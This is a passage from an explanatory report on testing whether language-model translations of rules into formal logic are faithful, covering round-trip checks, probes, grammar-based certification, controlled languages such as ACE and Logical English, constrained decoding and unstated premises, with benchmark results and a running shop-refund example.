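People who write specifications can remove some of this ambiguity before translation. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and a solver checked whether the five versions were equivalent. For 12 requirements, the versions differed in meaning. Two requirements, for example, set limits for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute, so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200. After a round of clarification, all five translations of every requirement agreed, although they could still agree on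 a meaning that the engineers did not intend. A shop could clarify its refund policy in the same way, but its customers' messages could still be ambiguous.

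## Testing whether a translation is faithful

A solver guarantees that its conclusions follow from the formulas, but it never receives the sentences that the formulas came from, so it cannot detect a mistranslation. Suppose a shop's policy is "Refunds above £500 need a receipt and a manager's approval," and the model's formula leaves out the receipt. Someone could write a second formula and have the solver compare the two, but the second formula might be the wrong one, and a third could be wrong too.

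*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) notes that comparing English with a formula is hard, but a theorem prover can easily compare two formulas. Tests of faithfulness therefore compare the formula with something that should agree with it, such as a second translation, a list of consequences, a set of concrete cases or the output of a grammar. They miss an error in the formula if the other side of the comparison has the same error.

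### Translating there and back

In *∀uto∃val*, Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) used a round trip to grade language models. Their program generates a random formula, and a model translates it into English. The same model, with no record of the first step, translates the English back into a formula, and a prover checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The starting formula is correct by definition, so any difference comes from the model's translations. A company checking a model's output starts from a sentence, so it has no correct formula for comparison.

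Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, adapted the idea to that situation:

1. A model turns the rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into English.
3. In another separate call, it turns that English into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas can ever differ.

The tests covered 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code, and used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with a vocabulary prepared in advance. When the formulas differed, the model redid the step it judged to have gone wrong first, for up to three rounds.

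They also needed a measure of faithfulness that didn't depend on the solver. A small separate model compared each original rule with its back-translation and flagged pairs that contradicted each other or seemed unrelated. The last two columns give the share of rules with this kind of drift after repair:

| Rules | Model | Passed at first | Passed after repair | Drift if passed | Drift if failed |
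|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% | 9% | 14% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% | 14% | 35% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% | 24% | 45% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 79% | 20% | 38% |

Rules that failed the solver's test drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed. Passing is therefore some evidence that a formula is faithful, but about 15% of the passing rules still drifted. Repair let 120 more rules pass, and the drift rate among passing rules stayed at about 15%.

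The drift detector also makes mistakes, especially on legal text, so one of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four each got a detail wrong, such as a bound or a qualifier. The sample is too small to show that formulas that pass are more likely to be faithful, but it suggests that most failures are false alarms. One likely reason is that a trip can fail in its second or third step even when the first formula is faithful. When Claude looked for the faulty step, it picked the last one more than half the time.

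### How an error survives the trip

A bigger concern is that the solver's test can pass a wrong translation, because it doesn't use the original sentence after the first step. In the receipt example, the first formula requires only a manager's approval. An accurate back-translation reads, "Refunds above £500 need a manager's approval," and an accurate third step turns this into the same formula again. The solver finds the two formulas equivalent, so the rule passes even though the receipt requirement is missing. More capable models in the later steps make this more likely, because they preserve whatever the first formula contains, including its errors.

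The solver therefore measures whether a formula keeps its meaning through translation, which is only indirectly connected with faithfulness. Amrollahi and colleagues found that the rules no repair method could fix had exceptions, nested conditions, limits that depended on another variable, or concepts missing from the vocabulary. Such rules are probably difficult at every step, so a failed round trip suggests that the first step was difficult too.

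Clark and Katz measured this weakness while evaluating their program FOL-Proof. They took correct formulas from two reasoning tests, ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, and made one change to each, such as removing a negation or reversing an "if … then". Then they translated the altered formulas into English and back. This round-trip test accepted 78% of the wrong formulas from ProofWriter and 84% of those from PrOntoQA. On a set of longer sentences, it rejected nearly everything, including 99% of the correct formulas, because the small models they used could rarely complete the round trip.

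Comparing the two English texts could catch the missing receipt, because one of them is the original sentence. In *VeriTrans*, Liu, Kodakandla and colleagues (2026) do this by measuring how many words the texts share. They translated 2,100 logic puzzles with GPT-4o-mini and kept the 68% of translations that scored at least 75 out of 100. The solver's answers were right for 94.2% of these puzzles and 94.5% of all the puzzles, so discarding the low-scoring translations did not improve the answers.

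The filter did favor better formulas. Of the translations that scored 90 or more, 98% were equivalent to the reference formula, compared with 54% of those that scored below 70. As on FOLIO, many wrong formulas still led to the right answer. However, losing a "not" hardly changes the share of words in common, and Liu and colleagues say their procedure doesn't test whether the formula means the same as the original text.

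### Checking what follows from the formula

A formula can also be tested by what follows from it. If the formula translates the shop's rule correctly, then it and the shop's payment of the £800 refund should together imply that the customer had a receipt. It should not imply that a £20 refund needs a manager's approval. The formula that omits the receipt fails the first of these tests, although it passed the round-trip test.

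*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) applies this idea to mathematics written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A language model reads the English statement and writes probes, which are statements that should follow from it, should not follow from it, or should imply it. The system translates the probes into Lean, and a prover tests how each one relates to the candidate formula. The formula's score drops as more results differ from the model's predictions.

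Testing only what should follow from a formula can miss formulas that are too strong. If the correct rule forbids only some refunds above £500, a formula that forbids all of them still implies everything the rule implies about those refunds, so it passes every such test. Only a statement that should not follow from the rule, or one that should imply the rule, can reveal the error.

To measure detection, Mohammad and Sheikh built DriftBench, a collection of about 2,100 mathematical statements with Lean formulas. They created the wrong formulas by mechanical changes, such as swapping two quantifiers or dropping a condition. The table shows how many wrong formulas each method caught when it also raised false alarms on about 3% of the correct ones, or 2% for the compile check:

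| Method | Wrong formulas caught |
|---|---|
| Probes written to expose specific kinds of error | 89.6% |
| General probes | 83.2% |
| Language model as judge | 63.3% |
| Back-translation into English | 58.9% |
| Trying to prove the formula | 41.2% |
| Checking that it compiles | 11.4% |

The system got its best result when it showed the model a correct statement next to a deliberately altered one and asked for probes that would tell them apart. The alterations were the same four kinds as the errors in the benchmark, which probably helped. But the method also did well on 384 formulas that a language model had written and two experts had labeled. It scored 0.77 against the experts' labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The experts scored 0.81 against each other, and the language model judge scored 0.58.

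This test has a problem with mathematical theorems. One of Mohammad and Sheikh's examples is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. If the translator swaps "some" and "every", the formula means only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Both versions are provable from Lean's mathematical library, and any two provable statements imply each other when that library is assumed, so no probe could separate them if the prover were powerful enough. The method works on such cases only because the prover stops after 30 seconds, usually too soon to prove a probe from scratch. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to remove most of their false alarms, but stronger provers would also make the test miss errors of this kind. Probing the shop's rule should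 not have this problem, because the rule isn't provable from logic alone.

The probes can also miss the relevant difference. In another example, the English statement was that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The translator wrote it for monoids, a broader class of structures in which an operation need not be reversible, and the monoid version is false. For a counterexample, take the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on under addition, and send 0 to 0 and every other number to 1, where two results are combined by taking the larger. Only 0 goes to 0, yet 1 and 2 both go to 1. The system nevertheless judged the translation faithful, and Mohammad and Sheikh call the change a difference of convention.

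A language model writes the probes and predicts their results. If it overlooks the receipt in the shop's policy, as the translator did, it won't write the probe that would expose the omission.

### Checking concrete cases

People can judge examples more easily than formulas. A shop manager who can't read logic can still say whether the shop may pay an £800 refund without a receipt. If the formula gives a different result, either the formula is wrong or the policy needs rewriting.

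*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* uses concrete cases to translate programmers' descriptions of what their code should do. Its system, Monty, has a language model write five candidate formulas for each description. Monty then runs the code on automatically generated inputs to see which candidates hold. The model also translates each candidate back into English and compares the result with the original description clause by clause, and Monty discards candidates that score poorly. If one remaining candidate holds for the code and another doesn't, Monty finds an input on which they differ and asks the programmer what should happen.

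The results for 96 descriptions were:

| Model | First attempt correct | Formulas returned | Returned formulas correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 75% | 81 | 89% |
| GPT-oss | 77% | 93 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 91 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 95 | 93% |

The weaker models gained most. With Claude Opus 4.8, the whole procedure produced 88 correct formulas, only one more than the model's first attempts.

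All the descriptions in this test were true of the code, so running the code was a good way to eliminate wrong formulas. On a separate set of 66 deliberately wrong descriptions, only 61% of the formulas returned with GPT-oss were correct, and 23% with Qwen2.5-Coder. The models tended to write formulas that matched the code instead of the description. A checker has to avoid this, because its purpose is to detect wrong statements. Comparing clauses was a weak safeguard. Given one correct and one incorrect candidate, it ranked the correct one higher only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

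Monty rarely needed the programmer to answer a question. In the main test, nine of 416 descriptions left it with a choice between two candidates, at least one of which was right. A program with access to the correct formula answered in place of the programmer, so the study doesn't measure how often real people would answer correctly.

A shop could use a solver to find cases where the candidate translations differ. If one candidate has *Amount > 500* and another has *Amount >= 500*, they differ only for a refund of exactly £500, and the manager can choose between them by answering one question. But if both candidates omit the receipt, she won't discover the omission from cases where they differ, so the shop would also need cases that someone chose independently of the formulas. This effort is reasonable for a policy that the shop formalizes once, but not for every message its chatbot writes.

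### A grammar as the second translator

In all these tests, a language model usually supplies the second opinion. If a translator gets 10% of sentences wrong and a second one makes unrelated errors at the same rate, both will be wrong on about 1% of sentences, and they will seldom produce the same wrong formula. But if misleading wording causes the errors, both could be wrong in the same way on nearly 10%. Using a different model or requiring several translators to agree reduces this risk, but models trained on similar text can still misread a sentence in the same way.

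FOL-Proof gets its second opinion from the hand-written ERG. Given a sentence and a model's formula, it works as follows:

1. It checks that the formula is well-formed.
2. The grammar produces up to 20 analyses of the sentence in MRS, and another program works out the possible scope orders, up to 120 in all.
3. A program called an adapter turns each result into a logical formula by fixed rules. It skips constructions for which it has no rule.
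4. FOL-Proof matches the names in the two formulas, allowing for differences in spelling and word form, such as *saw* and *see*.
5. A solver looks for a situation in which the model's formula and the grammar's formula differ. If there is none, they are equivalent.

FOL-Proof certifies the model's formula if it matches at least one reading of the sentence. For "every student saw a teacher", it accepts both the formula in which all the students saw the same teacher and the one in which they may have seen different teachers. It rejects a formula only if it has finished the search and none of the readings it could convert match. If it runs out of time, or can't convert enough of the sentence to decide, it abstains. Each certificate records the analysis, the scope order and the adapter rules, so an auditor can repeat the check without a language model.

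Clark and Katz first gave FOL-Proof the benchmarks' own correct formulas. It accepted all of them for PrOntoQA, for a third test called RuleTaker, and for LongFaithCheck, a harder test that they built themselves. On ProofWriter it accepted 78% and abstained on the other 22%. They then tested whether it could tell correct formulas from ones with a single deliberate error:

| Test | Method | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
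|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| | Qwen as judge | 80% | 98% |
| PrOntoQA | FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| | Qwen as judge | 95% | 98% |
| LongFaithCheck | FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| | Qwen as judge | 99% | 50% |

The perfect acceptance rate on ProofWriter was guaranteed, because Clark and Katz used only correct formulas that FOL-Proof had already certified. FOL-Proof's rejection of all 21,584 wrong formulas from ProofWriter and all 27,255 from PrOntoQA is better evidence.

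LongFaithCheck has 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, each with seven to ten predicates, and half the formulas are wrong. The best method based on language models, which used Qwen as a judge, got 74.4% of the pairs right. It accepted nearly all the correct formulas, but also half of the wrong ones.

The judges and round trips in these comparisons used small, weak models from 2024 (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini). When Clark and Katz tested formulas that these models had written, the rule "accept anything well-formed" distinguished correct formulas from incorrect ones better than any of the language model methods on ProofWriter and LongFaithCheck. A leading model from 2026 would probably be a much better judge, but they didn't test one.

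### Grammatical readings that nobody intends

On formulas written by language models, FOL-Proof agreed with the benchmarks at least 99.7% of the time. On LongFaithCheck and PrOntoQA, every disagreement was a formula that it certified and the benchmark counted as wrong. There were 10 on LongFaithCheck and 42 on PrOntoQA, and they followed three patterns:

| Sentence pattern | Benchmark's meaning | Meaning FOL-Proof certified | Cases |
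|---|---|---|---|
| "Some manager checked every refund." | One manager checked them all. | Each refund had some manager who checked it. | 5 |
| "Some refund is not approved." | At least one lacks approval. | No refund is approved. | 5 |
| "Gift cards are not refundable." | No gift card is refundable. | Not every gift card is refundable. | 42 |

The sentences here are invented, but the patterns and counts come from Clark and Katz. They regard the first pattern as a real ambiguity, and many readers would agree. In the other two, the grammar allows a reading that speakers would not normally intend. If they counted all 52 cases as ambiguity, accuracy on both tests would be 100%, but a shop could not treat them all that way. "Gift cards are not refundable" is a typical policy sentence. With the weaker formula, the solver would miss the contradiction if the chatbot promised to refund a gift card,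 and the shop would have a certificate for the translation that caused the mistake.

Longer sentences have more readings, so certifying a formula that matches *any* one of them is riskier. If its adapter supported the construction, FOL-Proof could certify a formula for "Managers approve refunds above £500 in writing" in which the refunds, rather than the approval, are in writing. A stricter version could require all readings to agree, but it would abstain on many sentences that people find clear.

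### What certification costs

Clark and Katz also used FOL-Proof as a gate in front of a reasoning program. The three small models translated each problem, and the program answered only if FOL-Proof had certified a translation of every premise and of the question. For comparison, they ran it with the first translation that was usable, without any check. The figures are shares of all questions:

| Test | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with FOL-Proof | Wrong, with FOL-Proof |
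|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 13.3% | 25.5% | 0% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 11.2% | 70.2% | 0% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 0.7% | 56.7% | 0% |

The program made no errors on the questions it answered, but it answered only a quarter of the ProofWriter questions. It can't answer a problem if even one premise lacks a certificate. On PrOntoQA, the gate increased the number of right answers because it could choose a certified translation from any of the three models instead of taking the first usable one.

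When a translation is rejected, the model can try again. Clark and Katz allowed up to three more attempts at each of 500 rejected translations from LongFaithCheck. When they told the model only that its formula had failed, it produced a certified one in 4.8% of cases. A short description of the problem raised the success rate to 22.8%, and showing the model the grammar's closest formulas raised it to 62.6%.

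The last method repairs many translations but weakens the check. A certificate is persuasive because a language model and a grammar produced the same formula independently. If the model has seen the grammar's formula, it may have copied that formula even when it expresses a reading nobody intended.

### From generated sentences to real policies

A typical sentence from these benchmarks is "If someone is luminous and they admire the otter then they are not placid." Programs generated most of the sentences from a limited set of patterns. For LongFaithCheck, a program produced each sentence and its correct formula from the same underlying structure. FOL-Proof's test on model-written formulas for ProofWriter also kept only the sentences its adapter could handle, 4,602 of 8,049.

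Each kind of text also needs its own adapter settings, called a profile. RuleTaker uses "the cat" as the name of one individual, while PrOntoQA treats "cat" as a property that many things can have. Clark and Katz built the profiles with a language model's help and adjusted them using benchmark examples. The finished rules are fixed and open to inspection, but the results show how FOL-Proof performs after being fitted to the text. A shop would have to do the same work for its own policy.

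The default profile excludes much of what policies contain, including "may" and "must", most expressions of time, quantifiers such as "most", and pronouns that refer to earlier sentences. The target logic has no functions or arithmetic, so it can express *Amount > 500* only as a single property such as *Over500*. Extending the adapter would help, but longer sentences would remain a problem. Clark and Katz say that such sentences can have thousands of analyses and an enormous number of scope orders, far beyond the default limits. FOL-Proof would abstain on many of them. For other sentences, the grammar has no correct analysis, as with about 9% of the Wikipedia items in the 2010 check. FOL-Proof would then reject a correct translation if it could convert one of the wrong analyses and finished its search.

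FOL-Proof also doesn't match synonyms, so the shop's vocabulary would cause problems. If a model correctly translates "The duty manager signed it off" as *Approved*, FOL-Proof can't certify the translation unless somebody has written a mapping rule for that wording. The shop would have to write such rules for AMR graphs too.

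## Having the model write in a controlled language

The methods described so far start from ordinary English and try to recover its meaning. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading, and a translator often can't tell from the sentence alone which reading the writer intended. The model can instead write in a controlled language, a restricted form of English in which each sentence has exactly one formula. An ordinary program then converts the text to logic by fixed rules, so no model translation needs testing. But the model may still write a sentence whose fixed meaning is wrong.

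### Attempto Controlled English

Attempto Controlled English (ACE) comes from the University of Zurich. In *Attempto*, Schwitter and Fuchs presented it as a language for software specifications that people could read as English and a computer could run as a program. According to *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019), it was the first controlled language that could be translated into first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some".

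*Controlled English for Reasoning on the Semantic Web* (De Coi, Fuchs and colleagues) lists what ACE permits. A simple sentence has a subject, a verb, any objects the verb needs, and optional adverbs and prepositional phrases, as in "A customer inserts two cards manually in the morning." Writers can add relative clauses and join sentences with "and", "or" or "if … then". They can also use "every", "no", "not", "can" and "must", or put a whole sentence after "it is false that" or "a clerk believes that".

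The shop's rule could read:

*If a customer receives a large refund then a manager approves the refund.*

In slightly simplified form, its formula is:

∀c ∀r ((Customer(c) ∧ Refund(r) ∧ Large(r) ∧ Receives(c, r)) → ∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approves(m, r)))

In the "if" part, "a" covers every customer and every refund. In the "then" part, "a" means that some manager exists. "The refund" refers back to the refund in the "if" part. A separate rule would define a large refund as one above £500.

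ACE excludes some ambiguous constructions and settles the rest with fixed rules, which Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* set out:

- **Scope** follows word order. "Every student sees a teacher" allows a different teacher for each student. For a single teacher, one writes "There is a teacher that every student sees."
- **Prepositional phrases** belong to the verb. In "A shop refunds a customer with a voucher", the voucher is part of the refunding. If the customer has the voucher, one writes "a customer who has a voucher".
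- **"And"** binds more tightly than "or", unless a comma comes before it.
- **Pronouns** such as "her" refer to the most recent available noun that fits in gender and number and isn't the subject of the same verb. In "A customer shows a manager her receipt", the receipt is the manager's. If it is the customer's, one writes "her own receipt".

The parser first builds a Discourse Representation Structure, the nested boxes described earlier. It can also output formulas that a theorem prover reads directly, as *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020) notes. But "can", "must" and "believes that" need additions to standard first-order logic, and an ordinary solver may not support those additions.

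### Logical English and Grammatical Framework

Logical English is more rigid than ACE. Its author first lists templates, with asterisks around the slots, and then writes rules that fit them:

```
the templates are:
*a manager* approves *a refund*.
*a refund* is payable.

the knowledge base shop includes:
a refund is payable
if a manager approves the refund.
```

A program turns these rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and reports an error for any sentence that fits no template. *Logical English for Law* (2023) gives examples from Italian citizenship law and the US tax code, and reports that writing laws this way helped identify ambiguities in them.

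The same words can mean different things in Logical English and ACE. The Logical English rule above covers every refund, but an ACE statement that begins "A refund is" describes only some unspecified refund. Prolog also treats whatever it can't prove as false, so a refund counts as unapproved if nobody has recorded an approval. That is reasonable if the shop's records are complete, but the checker can no longer return the verdict "consistent but not implied", which let the shop know when to ask the customer about approval.

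Grammatical Framework (GF) is a toolkit for building controlled languages. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) explains that a GF grammar has two levels. The abstract syntax defines the possible statements, such as a manager approving a refund, and a concrete syntax for each language specifies how to word them. GF can use the same grammar to parse and generate sentences, and a library for about 40 languages handles details such as verb agreement ("x is even" but "x and y are even"). *A Multilingual Semantic Wiki Based on Attempto Controlled English and Grammatical Framework* (2013) combines GF with ACE. GF does not guarantee that each sentence has only one meaning, so the author of a grammar has to keep ambiguous wordings out.

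### Blocking forbidden words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. Constrained decoding sets the probability of any token the grammar forbids to zero, scales up the others so they add up to one, and picks from those. After "Every refund that a manager", a grammar might allow "approves" and "rejects" but block "Friday". PENG, a controlled English similar to ACE, gives human writers comparable help by showing how a sentence can continue.

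Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens can't make a correct answer less likely if the prompt, format and preceding reasoning stay the same and the grammar permits the correct answer. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes the correct answer without constraints. At each step *t* along that answer, let *Z_t* be the total probability of the permitted tokens. With constraints, the probability of the correct answer becomes:

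p / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

No *Z_t* is greater than one, so the result is at least *p*. If *p* is 40% and forbidden tokens have a total probability of 20% at just one step, the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.40 / 0.80, or 50%.

If the grammar can't express the correct answer, the model can't write it. The decoder blocks tokens that the grammar doesn't permit, but it checks only one token ahead. A model might start to write "The shop pays the refund unless a manager objects" in a grammar that has no "unless". After "refund", the only permitted token may be a full stop, so a conditional promise becomes an unconditional one. The resulting sentence is valid and translates into one formula, and nothing in it shows that a condition is missing.

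### What the restriction costs

Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models answered less accurately when they had to use a structured format, and many researchers blamed constrained decoding. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately. It tested ten models on math, science and logic questions, with answers required in JSON (a common data format), XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For the six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

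The table shows average results for some of the models, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy without a format | Change when asked for a format | Change with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
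| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The newer commercial models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format without enforcing it. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with enforced JSON, but its math accuracy fell by 59 points with enforced XML. This matters for a controlled language because enforcing one would require its own grammar. The Claude and Grok services could enforce only JSON, so a company using them would have to parse each controlled sentence afterwards and request another if parsing failed.

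Nguyen and colleagues found that models performed at least as well with constrained decoding as with free writing when the prompt and format were the same. They tested eleven open models but used simple constraints, such as requiring an answer of exactly four letters. Controlled English restricts every phrase, so it could reduce performance more. The largest commercial models may be less affected than the models in these tests.

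Most of the loss disappears if a model answers freely first and then reformats its answer. Writing directly in LaTeX lowered the quality of GPT-5 nano's prose by 4.8 points, but reformatting a finished draft lowered it by only 1.5. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that small models in particular need this freedom because a rigid format can leave them no suitable place to write out intermediate steps, so they may give a wrong answer in a valid format.

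Constrained decoding can also be slow. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long to respond to school math problems with constrained decoding as with ordinary prompting. A shop could limit the delay by applying the grammar only to the one or two sentences that contain a promise.

### Turning formulas back into English

Fixed rules can also generate English from a formula, so that people who don't read logic can review it. Ranta's system, Informath, does this for mathematics. For example, it translates one formal statement about two odd integers, a and c, into English, French, German and Swedish. The English version ends with "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b."

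If a translator again omits the receipt from the shop's rule, the template's English omits it too, so a manager can notice the omission. A language model paraphrasing the formula might put the receipt back because refund policies usually mention one. Ranta cites this kind of invention as a reason to use fixed rules.

Templates don't remove every source of error, because somebody has to write an English phrase for each symbol. If the phrase for *Approved* is "a manager has approved the refund" but the shop's software also sets *Approved* when an assistant signs, the reviewer will read a clear but false sentence.

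Readability is another difficulty. Ranta notes that the output of earlier systems tends to become hard to read as statements grow more complex, and Informath tries to fix this by using more varied and natural wording. For a policy, such variation would need limits, because natural wording can be ambiguous. "For every refund, there is a manager who approves it" is clumsy but clear, while "A manager approves every refund" could also mean that one manager approves them all.

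### Ordinary readings of controlled sentences

The main objection to controlled English is that it looks like ordinary English. Attempto itself warns that an ACE sentence can have many meanings when someone reads it as full English. The sentences below are invented, but ACE's rules give them these meanings:

| Sentence | What most people would understand | What it means in ACE |
|---|---|---|
| "A large refund needs a receipt." | Every large refund needs one. | At least one large refund needs one. |
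| "Two managers approve a refund." | Perhaps each gives a separate approval. | They approve it together, in a single act. |
| "A refund is approved." | Somebody approved it. | It has the property "approved", which has no link to the verb "approve". |
| "The refund is valid", after mentions of an £800 refund and then a £20 one | Depends on the conversation | The £20 refund is valid. |

The third reading applies if ACE's dictionary lists "approved" as an adjective, because a passive sentence in ACE must specify who acted.

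Constrained decoding can't catch these mistakes, because all four sentences are grammatical. If the shop adopted the first one as a rule, the solver would accept an £800 refund without a receipt, as long as some other large refund might need one. Rendering the formula in different words would help, because "There is a large refund that needs a receipt" is obviously not what the shop meant. A stricter grammar could also forbid "a" at the start of a rule and require "every" or "there is".

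Adverbs cause a similar problem. ACE records an adverb as a separate condition on the event, joined to the others by "and". If its dictionary treated "probably" like "carefully", then "A manager probably approves the refund" would entail that a manager approves it. A company would have to keep such words out of the dictionary.

There is little evidence on how well models write controlled languages. Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *You Take the High Road, and I'll Take the Low Road*, had Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, translate rules from the UK Highway Code into Logical English. A syntax check found errors in two of four translations, and the model fixed neither. Three reviewers considered three of the four faithful, but only one was correct Logical English. In another example, the model made a sentence fit a template by changing "traffic on the main road" to "traffic at the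 main road".

One of the study's worked examples contains an error. The Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line unless the light is green. At amber, they may go on only if they have already crossed the line or are so close that stopping might cause a collision. The model wrote one rule that a car must stop if the light is not green, and another that it can go on at amber in either of those cases. Both rules apply to a car that has crossed the line at amber, so it must stop and may also go on. The model should have made the second rule an exception to the first, but the error is easy to miss because each rule reads much like the original.

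Frydman (2026) reports better results in *eXa-LM*, where GPT-4o rewrote problems in controlled French and a fixed parser turned them into Prolog. The system answered 92.9% of 182 FOLIO problems correctly. But it counted "uncertain" as "false", so the score isn't comparable with the earlier FOLIO results, which used three possible answers. A checker also needs to distinguish "uncertain" from "false".

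### How well people understand controlled languages

Experiments on controlled languages for human readers are mostly encouraging. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2015) reports that controlled English can improve comprehension, especially for complex texts and non-native speakers. Such studies show that simpler wording helps readers, but not that readers notice when a sentence's formal meaning differs from what they expect.

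Studies of languages that translate into logic are often small. For *RuleCNL* (2014), four people assessed about 50 business rules from two companies. The two business experts, who had no background in formal notations, said they understood 90% of the formalized rules. This figure is self-reported, and people may think they understand a sentence they have misread.

A controlled language is probably harder to write than to read. In *How Easy is it to Learn a Controlled Natural Language* (2014), four novices and two experts wrote descriptions of acids in 10-minute sessions. They produced between 3 and 30 sentences each, and all but one built a simple set of definitions, though the resulting logic was sometimes poor.

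Kuhn (2009), in *How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages*, proposed a better test of understanding and tried it on ACE. Participants look at a diagram of a situation and judge whether a sentence about it is true or false. An earlier experiment on another language had asked people to choose the right paraphrase from four in ordinary English, which they could also misread. Kuhn's method would suit the sentences in the table above. A diagram could show two large refunds, only one with a receipt, next to the sentence "A large refund has a receipt." A reader who answers "false" has taken the sentence in its ordinary sense.

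### Which outputs could use a controlled language

Rules are the best candidates for writing in a controlled language because a company writes them once and uses them many times, so it is practical to have people check every sentence. But Dal Pont and colleagues found it unclear how to formalize rules that give advice, such as the Highway Code's recommendation that drivers watch out for cyclists and pedestrians because they are not always easy to see.

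A controlled language could also work for short commitments. The shop's chatbot might have a grammar that allows only a few statements about paying, refusing or referring a refund. Once a statement passed the check, a template would turn it into the message the customer receives. But if the chatbot wrote its own reply and added a controlled summary for the checker, the reply could promise something that the summary left out. The check would then again depend on a model's translation.

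Plans suit a controlled language if each step comes from a fixed list of actions, and many AI agents already request actions in a structured format. Explanations, advice, sympathetic replies to complaints, and forecasts that need careful hedging would lose much of their value in controlled English.

The shop also can't ask its customers to write in ACE, so a model would still have to translate their messages into premises.

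## Supplying the premises that text leaves unstated

Even a perfect translation can leave a solver with nothing to prove. Suppose an employee of the shop writes, "Helen approved the £800 refund. So it has a manager's approval." The first sentence becomes *Approved(helen, refund)*, and the second becomes:

∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approved(m, refund))

Both formulas are faithful, but the second doesn't follow from the first, because Helen might be a cashier. Everyone at the shop knows that she is a manager, so nobody wrote it down. Adding the premise *Manager(helen)* makes the proof trivial.

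Ordinary writing constantly relies on facts it leaves unstated. A checker that uses only the stated facts will fail to prove many good claims, but if it fills in the missing ones, it will sometimes get them wrong.

### 61 proofs in 3,200 pairs

Researchers faced this problem well before chatbots. In 2005, a public competition called Recognising Textual Entailment began testing whether programs could tell if one short text followed from another. Johan Bos and Katja Markert built a system for it that looked for logical proofs, and Bos later developed it into a program called Nutcracker.

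Nutcracker starts with a wide-coverage parser based on categorial grammar, in which each word's category determines what it can combine with. Boxer then converts the parser's output into Discourse Representation Structures, the nested boxes described earlier, and converts those into first-order logic. A theorem prover searches for a proof that the first text entails the second, while another program searches for a counterexample.

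*Is there a place for logic in recognizing textual entailment?* (Bos, 2014) reports results for 3,200 pairs from the second and third competitions. Boxer produced a representation for nearly 98% of them, but Bos had no reference analyses to check these against. Without outside knowledge, Nutcracker found a proof for only 61 pairs. Of these proofs, 54 matched the official answers, a precision of 88.5%. About half the pairs were entailments, so Nutcracker proved roughly 3% of the entailments it should have.

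Bos concludes that the main problem was missing background knowledge. For example, the prover can derive "Mark David Chapman killed Lennon" from "Lennon was murdered by Mark David Chapman" only if it is given the fact that murdering is a kind of killing. WordNet, a dictionary that records such relations between words, led to 12 more proofs, 11 of them correct. Rules learned from the competition's own examples led to 52 extra proofs, 46 of them correct. One such rule is that someone with a role as a character plays the part of that character. Even with all these additions, Nutcracker found proofs for fewer than 5% of the pairs.

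Some of the added rules were also not always true. One let the prover treat whatever a person says as true. This usually works for newspapers, where "Authorities say Monica Meadows is in stable condition" is good evidence that she is. Bos notes that a better rule would take the speaker's reliability into account. In the shop's checker, the same rule would turn "the customer says a manager approved it" into *Approved*.

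### Problems that need little outside knowledge

FraCaS, a collection of 346 problems that linguists wrote in the 1990s, can test the rest of such a system separately, because its problems depend mainly on grammar and on words such as "every" and "most". In one problem, the premise is "Smith, Jones or Anderson signed the contract", and the question is whether Jones signed it. The answer is "unknown", which a reader can work out without knowing anything about the three people.

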